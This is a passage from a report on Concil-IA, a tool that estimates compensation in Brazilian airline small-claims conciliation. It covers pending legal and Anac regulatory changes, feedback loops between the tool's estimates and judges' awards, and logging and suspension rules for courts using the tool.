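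Practice differed between states. TJGO's *Decisao Oficio Circular n.o 418 2025* (2025), guidance from the state court in Goiás, interpreted the suspension narrowly in December. In Espírito Santo, Tribuna Online's *Ações contra companhias aéreas* (2026) reported as late as June on a technical note explaining that the suspension isn't automatic. Judgments from these months will therefore have gaps that vary from court to court, and a model trained on them could underestimate how common the suspended kinds of claim are.

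The Supreme Federal Court had still not ruled on the question by 1 September 2026, according to *O Super El Niño nas alturas* (Pereira and Melo, 2026). Meanwhile, courts continued to decide other cases. *Passageiro chega 10 horas atrasado ao destino após cancelamento de voo* (Ribeiro, 2026) reports one from São Paulo state that closely resembles the imagined passenger's case. Azul cancelled a flight for unscheduled maintenance, the traveller arrived about ten hours late, and the airline couldn't prove that it had helped him. The judge rejected Azul's claim of force majeure and awarded him R$7,000. *Azul é condenada a indenizar casal em R$ 25 mil* (Bezerra, 2026) reports that Azul must also pay a couple about R$25,000 over a cancelled flight, after offering them new seats only five days later. That total covers tickets, food and baggage as well as moral damages.

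#### What the open question does to the form

Concil-IA's screening treats bad weather as a reason to expect no compensation, which is the issue in the pending ruling. If the aeronautics code prevails, the form's weather question is still too broad, because the exemption applies only if air traffic control imposed a restriction. An airline that just blames "the weather" may owe the passenger money. If the consumer code prevails, some passengers delayed by storms may have good claims, and the form would discourage them. Toffoli also noted that judges disagree about whether passengers must prove their non-financial harm. A ruling that they must could lower awards or defeat some claims.

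The aviation regulator, Anac, has also changed its rules. Correio Braziliense's *Anac atualiza regras para passageiros em atrasos e cancelamentos de voos* (2026) reports that Anac approved the amendments on 22 September and that they take effect 30 days after official publication. Airlines must still provide food after two hours, and a hotel after four if the passenger has to stay overnight, but in exceptional situations they may reimburse her expenses within seven days instead. This complicates one of Concil-IA's most influential questions, which asks whether the airline helped. A passenger who bought her own dinner and was reimbursed could answer "yes" or "no".

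Bahia Notícias' *Nova regra da Anac limita responsabilidade de aéreas por atrasos e cancelamentos* emphasises that Anac's new rule frees airlines from liability in cases of force majeure. Folha de Pernambuco's *Anac reforça distinção entre assistência a passageiro e indenização por atraso* adds that providing meals or a hotel is not an admission of fault. But Jovem Pan's *ANAC atualiza regras para atraso e cancelamento de voo* points out that an Anac resolution neither replaces statute nor binds judges. Its effect on awards will therefore only show in later judgments.

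The mix of claims that reach court can change even when awards don't. Anac's *Manual do Usuário* describes Anac Passageiro, a platform that airlines must use to handle passengers' complaints. If the platform resolves the simple complaints, the claims that reach court will be harder than those the model was trained on.

#### Why adding new judgments is too slow

Suppose a ruling lowers the usual award for some type of claim from R$6,000 to R$4,000. If the team just adds each year's 140 judgments to the 1,851 behind its final model, the average award in the data is still R$5,860 after one year and about R$5,450 after five.

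The team therefore has to record the date and applicable rules for every judgment so it can remove the outdated ones. Until enough new judgments exist, the court should show no estimate for the affected claims. It can often prepare in advance. The Anac amendments, for example, went through a public consultation and a public hearing. Correio Braziliense reports that Anac plans to review the same resolution again in 2027 and 2028.

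Random assignment protects a trial from such changes better than a comparison over time does. In a randomized trial, a new ruling affects hearings with and without estimates alike. A court that instead compared 2025 with 2026 might attribute the effects of the suspension to its software.

### When estimates shape the next model's data

A second kind of failure can develop even if the law stays the same. Judges may see the estimates, or approve so many agreements near R$6,000 that that amount starts to seem normal. Their later awards then move towards the estimates, and the team trains the next version on those awards.

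Suppose judges would award R$6,000 on average without the tool. The team trains each version of the tool only on the latest awards, but something in the team's method, such as removing the highest awards, makes each version's estimates average R$700 less than the awards in its data. Judges move 40% of the way towards the estimate, about as far as people moved towards AI advice in the forecasting experiment.

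| Version | Average estimate | Average award afterwards | Error in the team's test | Gap from R$6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | R$5,300 | R$5,720 | R$700 | R$700 |
| Second | R$5,020 | R$5,608 | R$700 | R$980 |
| Third | R$4,908 | R$5,563 | R$700 | R$1,092 |
| Eventually | R$4,833 | R$5,533 | R$700 | R$1,167 |

In general, if J is the award without the tool, b the repeated error and w the share of the distance from J to the estimate that judges move, the estimate ends up at J − b/(1 − w). If judges moved 80% of the way, it would fall to R$2,500. A single mistake is less dangerous, because if only the first version were too low, each later one would be closer to R$6,000.

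The test can't detect the growing gap, because it compares the estimates with awards that earlier estimates have already lowered. It may even show an improvement. If judges moved 40% of the way towards every estimate, Concil-IA's average error would fall from R$1,672 to about R$1,000, although the model had no new information about the claims.

Training the model on settlements would make the problem worse. Parties who have seen an estimate of R$6,000 often settle near that amount, so the model would be learning from its own output.

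The most reliable protection is to keep holding hearings without estimates on some days, perhaps one in five, after the tool's trial ends. If the judges who decide those cases don't see estimates elsewhere, their awards show what the court would do without the tool. This is difficult in a small court, where the same judge also approves agreements that have an estimate attached. The UFSC court would also collect only about 28 such judgments a year, so several courts would have to pool theirs.

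### Logs and conditions for suspending the tool

To detect any of these failures, the court needs a record of each hearing under a code, with the key to the parties' names stored elsewhere:

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the hearing | Program version, date of the latest training judgment, assigned group, and whether each side has a lawyer |
| During the hearing | Answers on the form, each estimate and range, whether and when the conciliator showed them, the reason for withholding them, and the yes-or-no note on departures |
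| After the hearing | Agreed sum or award, date of payment, and whether the deciding judge had seen the estimate |

The court should decide what will make it suspend the tool before the first hearing, while nobody has a good result to defend. The limits below are suggestions based on Concil-IA's published errors:

| What happens | What the court does |
|---|---|
| A higher court, a new statute or Anac changes a rule behind one of the form's questions | Stops showing estimates for the affected claims the same day, until a lawyer has checked the form and the training data |
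| In the last 30 successful claims that went to judgment, the estimates were more than R$850 too high or too low on average | Suspends the tool and tests it again on recent judgments |
| More than 16 of the last 50 awards in successful claims fell outside the 80% range, where about 10 would be normal | Stops showing the range and the middle estimate until the team has corrected them |
| Claimants who saw the estimate received less on average than those who didn't, by more than chance would explain | Ends the trial and publishes the result |
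| Claimants without lawyers settle for clearly less, compared with judges' valuations, than those with lawyers, and the gap is wider than in hearings without estimates | Suspends the tool for claimants without lawyers and reviews a sample of their agreements |

If a tool's errors vary as much as Concil-IA's, chance alone would trigger the R$850 limit about once every five years at the UFSC court. These false alarms would do little harm, because conciliators can hold hearings without the tool's estimate, as they did before. The court would need at least two and a half months to collect thirty awards, so the rule about legal changes has to apply before then.

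Someone whose statistics don't improve with each settlement should have the power to suspend the tool, which rules out the judge who coordinates the conciliation centre. That person should also use the log to find the hearings a fault has already affected. If the judge hasn't yet approved an agreement, the court can call the passenger, tell her that the estimate was wrong and ask whether she still wants to settle.
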